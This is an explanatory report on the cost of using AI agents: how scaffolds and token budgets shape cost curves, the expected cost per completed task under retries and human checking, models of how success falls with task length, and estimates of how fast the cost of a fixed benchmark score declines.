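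*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) varied individual parts of a scaffold across four models and found that the effect of planning on cost depended on the model. Planning made weaker models more successful but more expensive, because it kept them from stopping early. For stronger models, it mainly lowered cost by reducing repeated checks, but it also slightly lowered the success rate. Models that were good with a command line performed better and cost less when it was their only tool. The cheapest way to manage long records was to delete text by fixed rules first and have the model summarize only after that.

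An expensive scaffold can still save money if it lets a cheaper model do the task. In *GVS5H* (2026), a scaffold with one manager and up to ten rounds of workers cost roughly three times as much as a single call and raised accuracy for every model. With this scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna matched a single call to GPT-5.6-Terra at less than half the price. Measurements of the cost of a fixed task should therefore cover different scaffolds as well as different models.

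### How METR draws its spending curves

Besides comparing scaffolds, researchers can measure how much an agent improves as it uses more tokens. METR publishes curves of time horizon against tokens, and the philosopher Toby Ord has used them to argue that frontier agents are getting more expensive per hour of work. What the curves can show depends on how METR constructs them.

METR does not test each agent separately at every level of spending. It gives the agent one fixed budget, records when each run ends, and works backwards. To find the result at a lower level of spending, it counts every run that was still going at that point as a failure:

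success rate at *x* tokens = successful runs that ended within *x* tokens ÷ all runs

It then calculates the time horizon from these adjusted results. Suppose an agent makes four runs with a budget of 8 million tokens. One succeeds after 1 million tokens, one submits a wrong answer after 2 million, one succeeds after 3 million, and the last succeeds after 7.9 million. The success rate is 25% at 2 million tokens, 50% at 4 million and 75% at 8 million.

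Such a curve gives a minimum for what the agent could achieve at each token budget. Anyone could get the result at 4 million tokens by stopping the runs there. But an agent that knew from the start that it had only 4 million might skip some checks, try a simpler approach or submit a rough solution earlier. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) warns that scores taken at different points in a single run match those from separate runs with different budgets only if the agent's behavior does not depend on what it expects to happen later. It recommends telling agents their budget. In the February comparison, METR did this by adding messages to Claude Code and Codex, so those agents could pace themselves for the full budget.

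The curve also covers only one combination of model, scaffold and effort setting. A user with little to spend might do better with a smaller model or lower effort. Finding the best achievable result at each price would require testing all of these options, each with its own budget.

Some of the curves jump at the end because the scaffold prompts an agent to submit its solution when it has nearly used up its token budget, so a number of successful runs end at almost the same point. In the example, the fourth run might have had a working solution after 3 million tokens and used the rest of its budget to polish it, but the curve would show the success in the last 100,000 tokens. With a budget of 4 million, the prompt would have come earlier, and the jump would probably have moved with it.

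Liu and Han show that a cutoff on output tokens can make comparisons between scaffolds misleading. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed about 83% of the easier tasks in each of their three scaffolds, at nearly the same cost. When Liu and Han counted every attempt that had used more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure, the pass rates fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. The less the model typically wrote in a scaffold, the higher that scaffold ranked. The limit was applied after the runs, so no agent had tried to work within it, and mini-SWE-agent cost only 3% more per attempt than Claude Code.

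Converting tokens to dollars at one average price also makes long runs look too expensive compared with short ones. As a run gets longer, a growing share of its tokens comes from the cache, and cached tokens cost less. METR cautions against comparing the token use of different models on its graph, because their APIs and scaffolds differ.

### Budgets that are too high or too low

Kwa and colleagues wanted to measure ability rather than cost efficiency, so they set token limits high enough for success rates to level off. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but evaluators spend more than a careful user would, because they must pay for extra tokens that barely raise the success rate to confirm that it has leveled off.

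GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a limit of 32 million tokens per attempt, but METR found that the gains beyond 5 million were modest. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs succeed after 2 million tokens each and the other 50 never finish. With a limit of 5 million tokens per run, the 100 runs use 350 million. With a limit of 32 million, they use 1.7 billion, almost five times as many, for the same 50 successes. The difference is usually smaller in practice, since most of the failed attempts in Liu and Han's study ended because the model stopped by itself. Still, the average cost of attempts under a generous limit is a poor estimate of what a success needs to cost.

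A limit that is too low can make a model look less capable than it is. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual budgets. Results on hard mathematics problems, expert-knowledge questions and command-line tasks kept improving well past the usual limits. They warn that an apparent plateau can come from a cap on turns or time rather than from the model. In cybersecurity tests, their colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that extra budget mostly added cost until around November 2025, but recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

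The rules for ending a run also affect its cost. In one version of the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, the scaffold reported whether each answer was right, and the run ended at the first correct one. In the other, the scaffold confirmed only that the answer had been saved, and the run continued until the model ran out of tokens or repeatedly submitted the same solution. So a model could solve a problem at the same point in both versions but cost far more in the second.

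Some evaluators deliberately keep the token budget low. METR quotes AISI as saying that it capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a time horizon. A horizon measured this way reflects what the model can do within that cap. An hourly cost based on it would not be comparable with one based on METR's larger budgets, even for the same model.

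## From the cost of an attempt to the cost of a completed task

An agent that costs $5 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $10 per completed task, because it takes two attempts on average to succeed. This calculation relies on assumptions that often fail for agents, especially on long tasks.

### Dividing by the success rate

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of one correct solution to a problem as

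cost-of-pass = *C* / *R*

where *C* is the average cost of an attempt, counting failed runs as well as successful ones, and *R* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance, a correct solution takes 1/*R* attempts on average, so four at a success rate of 25%. A model that can never solve the problem has an infinite cost-of-pass.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that a failure doesn't change the odds that the next attempt will succeed. It also assumes that the user can recognize a failure for free, but real tasks, unlike benchmarks, usually have no answer key.

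The average cost per completed task depends on whether the agent retries the tasks it fails. Suppose an agent costs $1 per attempt and has two tasks, one that it always solves and one that it solves 20% of the time. If it tries each task once, it spends $2 and completes 1.2 tasks on average, or $1.67 per completed task. If it retries until both are done, it spends $1 on the easy task and an average of $5 on the hard one, or $3 per completed task. If it could never solve the hard task, the cost per completed task would be $2 with single attempts and infinite with unlimited retries.

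Erol and colleagues calculate the cost separately for each problem, as in the second method. To keep the average finite, they add a human expert as an alternative to the model and use the cheaper of the two. On two-digit addition, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as the small model Llama-3.1-8B. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the average cost with the expert available was $2.85 for o1 and $15.33 for Llama. Most of the $15.33 is presumably the expert's pay. The method slightly understates the cost of using weak models, since it assumes the user knows in advance which problems to give to a person and never pays for a hopeless attempt first.

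They also found that spending more on each answer rarely lowers the cost-of-pass. In majority voting, for instance, the model answers several times and the user takes the most common answer. Three votes cost three times as much as one, so they lower the cost-of-pass only if they more than triple the success rate, which is impossible for a model already right over a third of the time.

### A cheap model and a reliable one

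Amazon's new model Ergo shows how much the cost of a failure can matter. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo solved 65.4% of the company's internal software engineering tasks at an average of $1.41 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon says Ergo costs a tenth as much as Opus 5.5, which implies about $14.10 per attempt for Opus.

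| | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $1.41 | $14.10 |
| Success rate | 65.4% | 85.3% |
| Cost per completed task if failures are free | $2.16 | $16.53 |
| Failures per completed task, with retries | 0.53 | 0.17 |

If failures cost nothing, a completed task costs about 7.7 times as much with Opus as with Ergo. But Ergo fails more than twice as often. The Rundown AI advises buyers to compare the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human review.

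If the agent gets one attempt at each task and a person fixes each failure at a cost of *F*, the average cost per task is $1.41 + 0.346*F* with Ergo and $14.10 + 0.147*F* with Opus. Opus is cheaper when *F* is above about $64, which is about an hour and a quarter of work for a programmer paid $50 an hour.

The threshold is lower if the user retries until the task is done and pays for each failure. Ergo then loses its advantage once a failed attempt costs about $40, or 2.9 Opus attempts. The threshold is the same if a person reviews every attempt, because each completed task includes exactly one successful attempt with either model. A 48-minute review at $50 an hour would therefore cancel out the tenfold difference in the cost of an attempt.

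When failures are easy to spot, a user can do better than either model alone by running Ergo first and giving Opus only the tasks Ergo fails. At average prices, this costs $1.41 + 0.346 × $14.10, or about $6.30 per task, less than half the cost of using Opus for everything. The real cost would probably be somewhat higher, because the tasks left for Opus would be harder than average. The combination should also complete at least as many tasks as Opus alone.

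Amazon's own results on other tests show how much the comparison depends on the task. On its internal tests of very long tasks, Ergo solved 20.5% and Opus 60.1%. If an Ergo attempt there also cost a tenth as much as an Opus attempt, which Amazon does not report, Ergo's cost advantage per completed task would shrink from 7.7 times to 3.4 times. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Ergo scored slightly higher than Opus (74.2% against 71.3%), so a higher cost per failure would strengthen the case for Ergo.

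The tenfold cost gap may not hold elsewhere either. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien ran both models once on the same job, turning a podcast transcript into a title, a summary and a list of links. Ergo cost between 21 and 35 cents, and Opus cost $1.04, three to five times as much. Both runs would count as completed tasks in a simple success rate, even though Opus's result had 32 verified links and Ergo's had 20.

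### The half-life model

A single success rate hides the effect of task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for it, using METR's data. For each minute that a task would take a human, the agent has the same chance of failing. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is then

p(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6.25% of eight-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

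Ord's suggested explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks and the agent has to get every one right. The chances of success on each subtask would then multiply, so the overall success rate would fall exponentially with the number of subtasks. This would also mean that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The model predicts that the horizon for 80% success is 0.32 times the horizon for 50%. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a quarter (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The model fit humans less well. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so the model predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed over 20%.

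To turn this into a cost, suppose that an attempt costs *c* dollars per hour of task length. An attempt then costs *c* × *t*, and dividing by the success rate gives

cost per completed task = *c* × *t* × 2^(*t*/*h*)

If *h* is two hours and *c* is $1, a two-hour task costs $2 per attempt and takes two attempts on average, for a total of $4. An eight-hour task is four times as long, but it costs $8 per attempt and takes 16 attempts on average, for a total of $128, which is 32 times as much.

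A person's pay grows only in proportion to the hours worked, so the person becomes cheaper once a task is long enough. With a wage of *w* dollars an hour, the two costs are equal when *t* = *h* × log₂(*w*/*c*). For *w* = $50, that is 5.6 times the horizon, or about 11 hours. Cutting the cost of inference to a tenth would raise this limit to about 18 hours, while doubling the agent's horizon would raise it to almost 23. If the half-life model is right, very long tasks can become affordable only if agents become more reliable, because cheaper inference helps little.

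### A declining failure rate

That conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Hamilton (2026) fitted the METR data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things survive. It adds one number to the half-life model, the shape parameter κ:

p(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is the half-life model. If κ is below 1, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Larger models failed less often overall, but they did not clearly tend to have a lower κ. The estimates for weak models are uncertain because those models failed so early.

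In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the failure rate probably declines during a task, because κ was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have settled the question, since adding a parameter to a statistical model never makes its fit worse.

METR's own logistic curve also falls much more slowly than the half-life model on long tasks. The table compares the three models for an agent with a two-hour horizon that costs $1 per hour of task length. METR's curve is given the typical slope from the original data, so its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon.

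| Task length | Half-life model | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's curve | Human at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1.41 | $1.58 | $1.55 | $50 |
| 2 hours | $4 | $4 | $4 | $100 |
| 4 hours | $16 | $11 | $11 | $200 |
| 8 hours | $128 | $39 | $34 | $400 |
| 16 hours | $4,096 | $179 | $112 | $800 |
| 40 hours | $42 million | $2,600 | $570 | $2,000 |

For tasks of up to about four hours, the choice of curve makes little difference. At 40 hours, the half-life model gives an absurd cost of $42 million, the Weibull curve gives somewhat more than a person's pay, and METR's curve gives much less. The human becomes cheaper at 11 hours under the half-life model, 36 hours under the Weibull curve and about 180 hours under METR's. The Weibull figures are uncertain too, since a κ of 0.9 would put the cost of the eight-hour task at $89.

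Price cuts also matter much more under the two gentler curves. With the Weibull curve, making inference ten times cheaper raises the limit from 36 hours to 77, slightly further than doubling the horizon does. With METR's curve, the cost per completed task grows a little more slowly than the square of the task's length, and a tenfold price cut raises the limit by a factor of 15.

Neither curve clearly fits the data better. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven, with a slight overall advantage for the logistic. The curves nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the data is, and separate on tasks that are very short or very long for the agent. Any estimate of whether a 40-hour task is affordable for an agent with a two-hour horizon therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve.

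Agents now have much longer horizons than two hours, but the same uncertainty applies at a larger scale. For an agent with a 20-hour horizon and the same hourly price, every task length and cost in the table would be ten times as large. The table also assumes that doubling a task's length doubles the cost of an attempt. If rereading the growing record makes the cost more than double, all three columns of agent costs rise faster.

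### When retries stop helping

All three curves give an average success rate for tasks of a given length. Calculating the cost of retries from that average assumes that every task of that length is equally hard for the agent. METR's results for GPT-5 contradict this assumption, because the model always solved about a third of the tasks, always failed about a third and sometimes solved the rest.

Suppose an agent tries 600 two-hour tasks at $2 per attempt. It always solves 200 of them, never solves another 200, and has an even chance on each attempt at the last 200. Its average success rate is 50%, so the simple formula gives $4 per completed task however many retries it takes. If the user retries every failure, the real costs are as follows:

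| Round | Attempts | Newly completed tasks | Cost per newly completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 300 | $4 |
| 2 | 300 | 50 | $12 |
| 3 | 250 | 25 | $20 |

If attempts had been independent, the second round would have completed 150 tasks and the third another 75. Here, retries can never raise the total above 400, and most of the money in the later rounds goes to tasks the agent cannot do. A failure is evidence that the agent cannot do the task, so after one or two failures it usually makes more sense to try another model or a person than to run the same agent again.

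METR's figures come from only about six runs per task, so "always fails" may be too strong. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task will fail six times in a row 53% of the time. Given enough attempts, an agent would therefore solve some of the tasks that look hopeless, but at ten attempts per success this would be expensive.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks could also explain Hamilton's declining failure rate. Ord pointed out in 2025 that if each task has its own constant failure rate, the combined curve still falls more slowly than an exponential, because tasks with high failure rates drop out early and mostly easy ones remain at great lengths. So a κ of 0.6 may partly reflect that some long tasks are easy for agents, and doesn't necessarily mean that agents become steadier as they work. To the extent that task mix explains the gentler curve, it doesn't imply better odds on a hard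 task.

The costs in the earlier table are still correct as averages if the user attempts each task once and drops the failures. Each average is then total spending divided by completed tasks, which requires no assumption about independence. On the Weibull curve, for example, a user with a hundred eight-hour tasks would spend $800 and get about 20 of them done, at $39 each. But a user who needs one particular task done cannot count on getting it for $39.

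### The cost of checking

Human review can easily cost more than the agent. Suppose a person paid $50 an hour takes a tenth of a task's length to check each attempt. Checking then adds $5 per hour of task length to the agent's $1, which raises the cost of a completed two-hour task from $4 to $24.

For an eight-hour task, each attempt costs $8 to run and $40 to check. A completed task costs $768 in the half-life model, $236 on the Weibull curve and $206 on METR's, compared with $400 for a person doing the work. Even if inference were free, checking would cost $640, $197 and $172, respectively. Making the model cheaper therefore saves very little here, but raising its success rate saves both compute and the reviewer's time.

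Automatic tests can make checking almost free, which helps explain why agents are so useful for programming. But tests miss things. METR has found that agents' results look substantially worse when people assess the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

Missed errors become a bigger problem when the success rate is low. Suppose a test accepts every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones, and the user retries until something passes. With a 50% success rate, about 95% of the accepted solutions are correct. At 6.25%, the half-life model's rate for eight-hour tasks, only 57% are, since the agent produces 15 wrong solutions for every right one. Accepting wrong solutions also makes the work look less expensive, because the user pays $73 per accepted solution instead of the $128 they would pay if the test caught every error.

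### Splitting a task into parts

Checking an agent's work partway through can reduce the number of expensive failures. In the example, a two-hour task costs $4 on all three curves. If a user can split an eight-hour task into four two-hour parts and check each one before starting the next, the total is $16, compared with $128, $39 or $34 in one run. Including human review at a tenth of the task length, the total is $96, still far below the $400 it costs for a person to do the task.

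The saving comes from the checks. Without them, if each of four parts has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all four are right is only one in 16, the same as under the half-life model for the undivided task. Shorter runs also reduce the cost of rereading. At Fable 5.2's prices, the 100-step run priced earlier cost $6.22, while two separate 50-step runs cost $5.30.

Splitting a task into very small parts saves less than it might seem to. In the half-life model, eight one-hour parts cost $11.30 before the cost of checking, only $4.70 less than four two-hour parts, and someone still has to define each part and combine the results. The curves also give different estimates of how reliable agents are on short tasks. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the horizon for 99% success at a twentieth of the length that METR's curve predicts. This makes it hard to estimate the cost of a plan in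 which hundreds of tiny steps must all succeed.

Many long tasks are hard to split at all. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent starting on the next part would need that history in its instructions, and if anything were missing, the agent could repeat an approach that had already failed.

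Splitting a task also doesn't help with parts that the agent always fails. If a third of two-hour parts were like this, and they were spread at random, only about 20% of four-part tasks would have none. In the rest, a person would have to step in, but only to do the parts the agent couldn't. Across all tasks, this would average about 2 hours 40 minutes of the eight hours. At $50 an hour, that comes to $133 per task, several times what the agent costs but a third of the cost of doing the whole task by hand.

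## The cost of the same task over time

Model prices and success rates change every few months, so any cost per completed task holds only for a particular date. To track the cost of the same task over time, researchers choose a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Estimates of how fast this cost falls range from being divided by about 2 each year to being divided by 900.

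Comparing models with the same score largely controls for failed attempts, because models with the same success rate need the same number of attempts per correct answer.

### From prices to a trend

Adamczewski (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, used this method for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. One trend starts with GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. That is a low bar, since guessing would score about 25%. The method goes through later models in order of release and keeps each one that scores at least 33% and costs less than every earlier model that did. Epoch AI's data gives this series, with prices that average three parts input to one part output:

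| Model | Date | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

The next step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

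log(price) = *a* − *b* × *t*

If *t* is in years and the logarithms are natural, the price falls by a factor of e^*b* each year. Here *b* is about 3.7, so the price falls 40-fold a year. Using only the first and last prices would give about 27-fold. The fitted line is steeper because it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

Epoch AI found that the price of reaching various scores on six benchmarks fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The 900-fold figure seems to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o scored 53% in May 2024 at $7.50 per million tokens, and Phi 4 matched that in December for 12 cents. The price therefore fell 62-fold in seven months, and the rate of 900-fold a year is an extrapolation from four models.

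These prices are per token, not per task. Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they generate far more tokens than other models before answering. It also checked six of its trends against the measured cost of running the benchmark and found similar declines. The largest gap was between a 400-fold decline in token price and a 200-fold decline in full cost.

### How much the choice of regression matters

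WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and revises it after feedback. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per task. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, gets the same score for 0.14 cents per task, about 1/430 as much.

For scores from 5% to 55% on WeirdML, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months up to mid-2025, or 64-fold a year. Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, has a shorter cost history but shows a decline of the same general size. The exact rate depends heavily on how one fits the line:

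| The fit minimizes errors in | WeirdML: halving time (yearly decline) | Aider Polyglot: halving time (yearly decline) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2.4 months (33-fold) | 2.4 months (31-fold) |
| Both cost and time | 2.0 months (65-fold) | 1.4 months (370-fold) |
| Time | 1.7 months (150-fold) | 1.0 months (3,200-fold) |

All three fits would agree if every point lay on the line. The slope in the top row divided by the slope in the bottom row equals R², the share of the variation that the line explains. R² is about 0.70 for WeirdML and only 0.42 for Aider Polyglot, so the 3,200-fold figure mostly reflects scatter in the data. The top row is the best choice for predicting what a score will cost at a given date, because that fit minimizes the error in predicted cost. It gives just over 30-fold a year on both benchmarks.

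The timing of releases can also change the slope. If a company releases an expensive model one day and a cheaper one with the same score the next, the series starts with a steep drop that would not appear if both came out on the same day. The WeirdML series uses mid-2025 prices for older models. This matters little for closed models, whose prices rarely change, but hosts of open models may have cut their prices since release.

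### Five to ten times cheaper each year

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) made a more careful estimate in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs by archived prices from Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks models' prices and performance. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025 and come from the cheapest provider of each model. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

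Instead of following one score at a time, they fitted a single equation to each benchmark:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further gains are harder to get. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in the cost of a fixed score. This method uses far more models, but it assumes every score gets cheaper at the same rate.

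The main results cover only the best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model beat on both score and cost. The table shows the yearly decline with 90% confidence intervals. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run.

| Benchmark | Best-value models | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) |
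| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a decline of 5 to 10 times a year. The evidence is good for science questions and mathematics. But for the software engineering benchmark, which is the closest to agents' ordinary work, the interval runs from a cost increase of about 50% to a 32-fold decline.

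The single rate for each benchmark also hides how much the rate varies by score. Among models grouped by GPQA Diamond score, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

The researchers compared open-weight models with the rest to find out why costs fell. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On GPQA Diamond, the 5.3-fold decline is the product of three factors: 1.43 for cheaper hardware, 3.22 for algorithmic progress and 1.15 for competition. "Algorithmic progress" covers every technical improvement apart from hardware, including better training data.

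The competition factor is very uncertain. The same calculation for Mock AIME gives 2.5, and the confidence intervals for open-weight models and all best-value models overlap on both benchmarks. The hardware factor also looks slightly wrong. It assumes that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, but it is based on an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, which lowers costs by only 23%. Correcting this would raise algorithmic progress to about 3.5-fold. Using the newer figure in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a 49% yearly rise since 2023, would give 3.1-fold, so the estimate of "about three" holds in both cases.

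Training algorithms seem to have improved at a similar rate. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which is about a 2.7-fold reduction each year.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best model available on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. That range is rough because it is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. The cost can rise even as prices fall, because setting a new record can take enough extra inference to outweigh the price cuts. When they hold cost constant, about half of the apparent progress in GPQA Diamond scores disappears.

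### Estimates from 2026

The most recent large estimate comes from another Epoch AI report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes its results. On five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, the cost of achieving a given score fell by 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. The annual decline was 16- to 19-fold on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games.

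In their main example, the cost fell much faster than average. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at a cost of about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored the same for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold decline. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold in that time.

The example is extreme partly because 75% was still a high score in early 2025. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls by 66% per quarter at first (75-fold a year) but by only 32% per quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). They suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors catch up.

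Economists have measured the decline with hedonic indexes, which estimate how price depends on quality and date across all the models on sale. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that quality-adjusted token prices fell by 71% a year, or 3.4-fold, between February 2024 and October 2026. The prices of existing models changed much less, so users have to keep switching models to get these savings. An index that follows the same versions from week to week fell by 14% a year. When weighted by use, it rose by about 11%, because Google and DeepSeek ended low launch prices on two popular models.

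*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that quality-adjusted prices fell more slowly, by 0.73 log points (about 2.1-fold) a year. It also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell.

That figure is compatible with a 13-fold decline because the two cover different sets of models. Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Roodman looks for the cheapest way to reach each score. Gundlach and colleagues found the same contrast in their data. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a fixed score fell 4.6-fold a year for the best-value open-weight models but only 1.2-fold for all open-weight models, and the interval for the 1.2-fold estimate includes the possibility of no decline.

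Token prices fall even more slowly when they aren't adjusted for quality. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that they halve every 1.10 years for budget models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. The table compares the estimates.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly decline |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Lowest token price for a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| WeirdML | Lowest cost per task for a fixed score | 33- to 150-fold |
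| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost per question for a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark cost for a fixed score, best-value models | 5- to 12-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Quality-adjusted token price, whole market | 3.4-fold |
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted token price, whole market | 2.1-fold |
| Du | Token price of budget models | 1.9-fold |

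Estimates differ largely because some follow the cheapest models and others follow the whole market. They also depend on which scores are tracked, because costs fall fastest just after models first reach a score. Epoch AI's fastest trends in 2025 were for scores that models had only just reached. The period covered also affects the result, and Epoch AI's median decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold when it dropped the data from before 2024. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures to counting the extra tokens of reasoning models, leaving out the market's first years and having almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

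The most reasonable estimate is that the cost of answering short, checkable questions falls by a factor of about 5 to 13 a year for someone who always switches to the best-value model. The higher figures describe the first months after a breakthrough or depend on small samples.

### Why the same score gets cheaper

One cause is that smaller models now do what only large ones used to. For each token, a model calculates with its active parameters, which are the internal numbers it uses for that token, and the chip has to fetch all of them from memory. The amount of calculation and the amount of data fetched both grow in proportion to the number of active parameters. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, lists several ways to reduce this number. One is distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one. Another is a mixture-of-experts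 model, which has many parameters but uses only a few groups of them for each token.

Providers have also found cheaper ways to serve a model of a given size. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. Other methods compress the stored results of earlier processing or let the model skip parts of a long context.

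Gundlach and colleagues found that input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices in their data from 2025. This should help agents in particular, although cached input is priced separately.

Newer models can also reach the same result with fewer tokens. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost fell about threefold rather than ninefold. A threefold drop in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year, which is at the lower end of Gundlach and colleagues' range.

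An agent that takes fewer steps also rereads less. At Fable 5.2's cached prices, cutting the earlier 100-step run to 50 steps would lower the bill by 57%. Developers can aim for this in training. Denain notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Better chips account for a smaller part of the decline. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Raw computing speed may understate the gain for agents, whose long contexts also need fast memory and fast connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That is about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of computing capacity.

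Competition can lower prices only so far, because no host can sell below cost forever. Technical improvements have no such obvious limit, so how long prices can keep falling depends on which of the two is causing more of the decline.

### Are high launch costs temporary?

Toby Ord argues that recent models improve largely by using more inference, which users have to pay for each time they use the model. His related claim about the hourly cost of frontier agents rests on models that were all state of the art at release. In a reply to Ord, Denain agrees that new abilities can be expensive at first but expects this to pass quickly, because the cost of a fixed ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

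Suppose the first AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model does the job for $50,000. At the faster rate, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slower rate, it costs $10,000 and then $2,000. The price halves in less than four months at the faster rate and in about five at the slower one.

Evidence from 2026 supports Denain's view of how fast cheap models catch up. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) found that current budget models match the previous quarter's flagship models on most agentic and professional benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Once an open-weight model can do a task, many hosts can compete to offer the model.

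The argument applies well to a company with a fixed set of jobs, such as sorting invoices or converting old code. It applies less to a company that moves on to harder jobs as soon as models can handle them, because that company pays the launch price each time.

Denain also gives reasons the decline might slow. There is probably a size below which a model cannot be a good general agent, however well its developer trains it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured decline may be faster than the real one.

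### What benchmark costs can miss

Contamination makes this problem worse. If a small model has seen a benchmark's questions in training, it can reach the target score without having the ability the score should measure, and the cost of that ability then seems to fall sharply. Training on very similar problems can have a milder version of the same effect.

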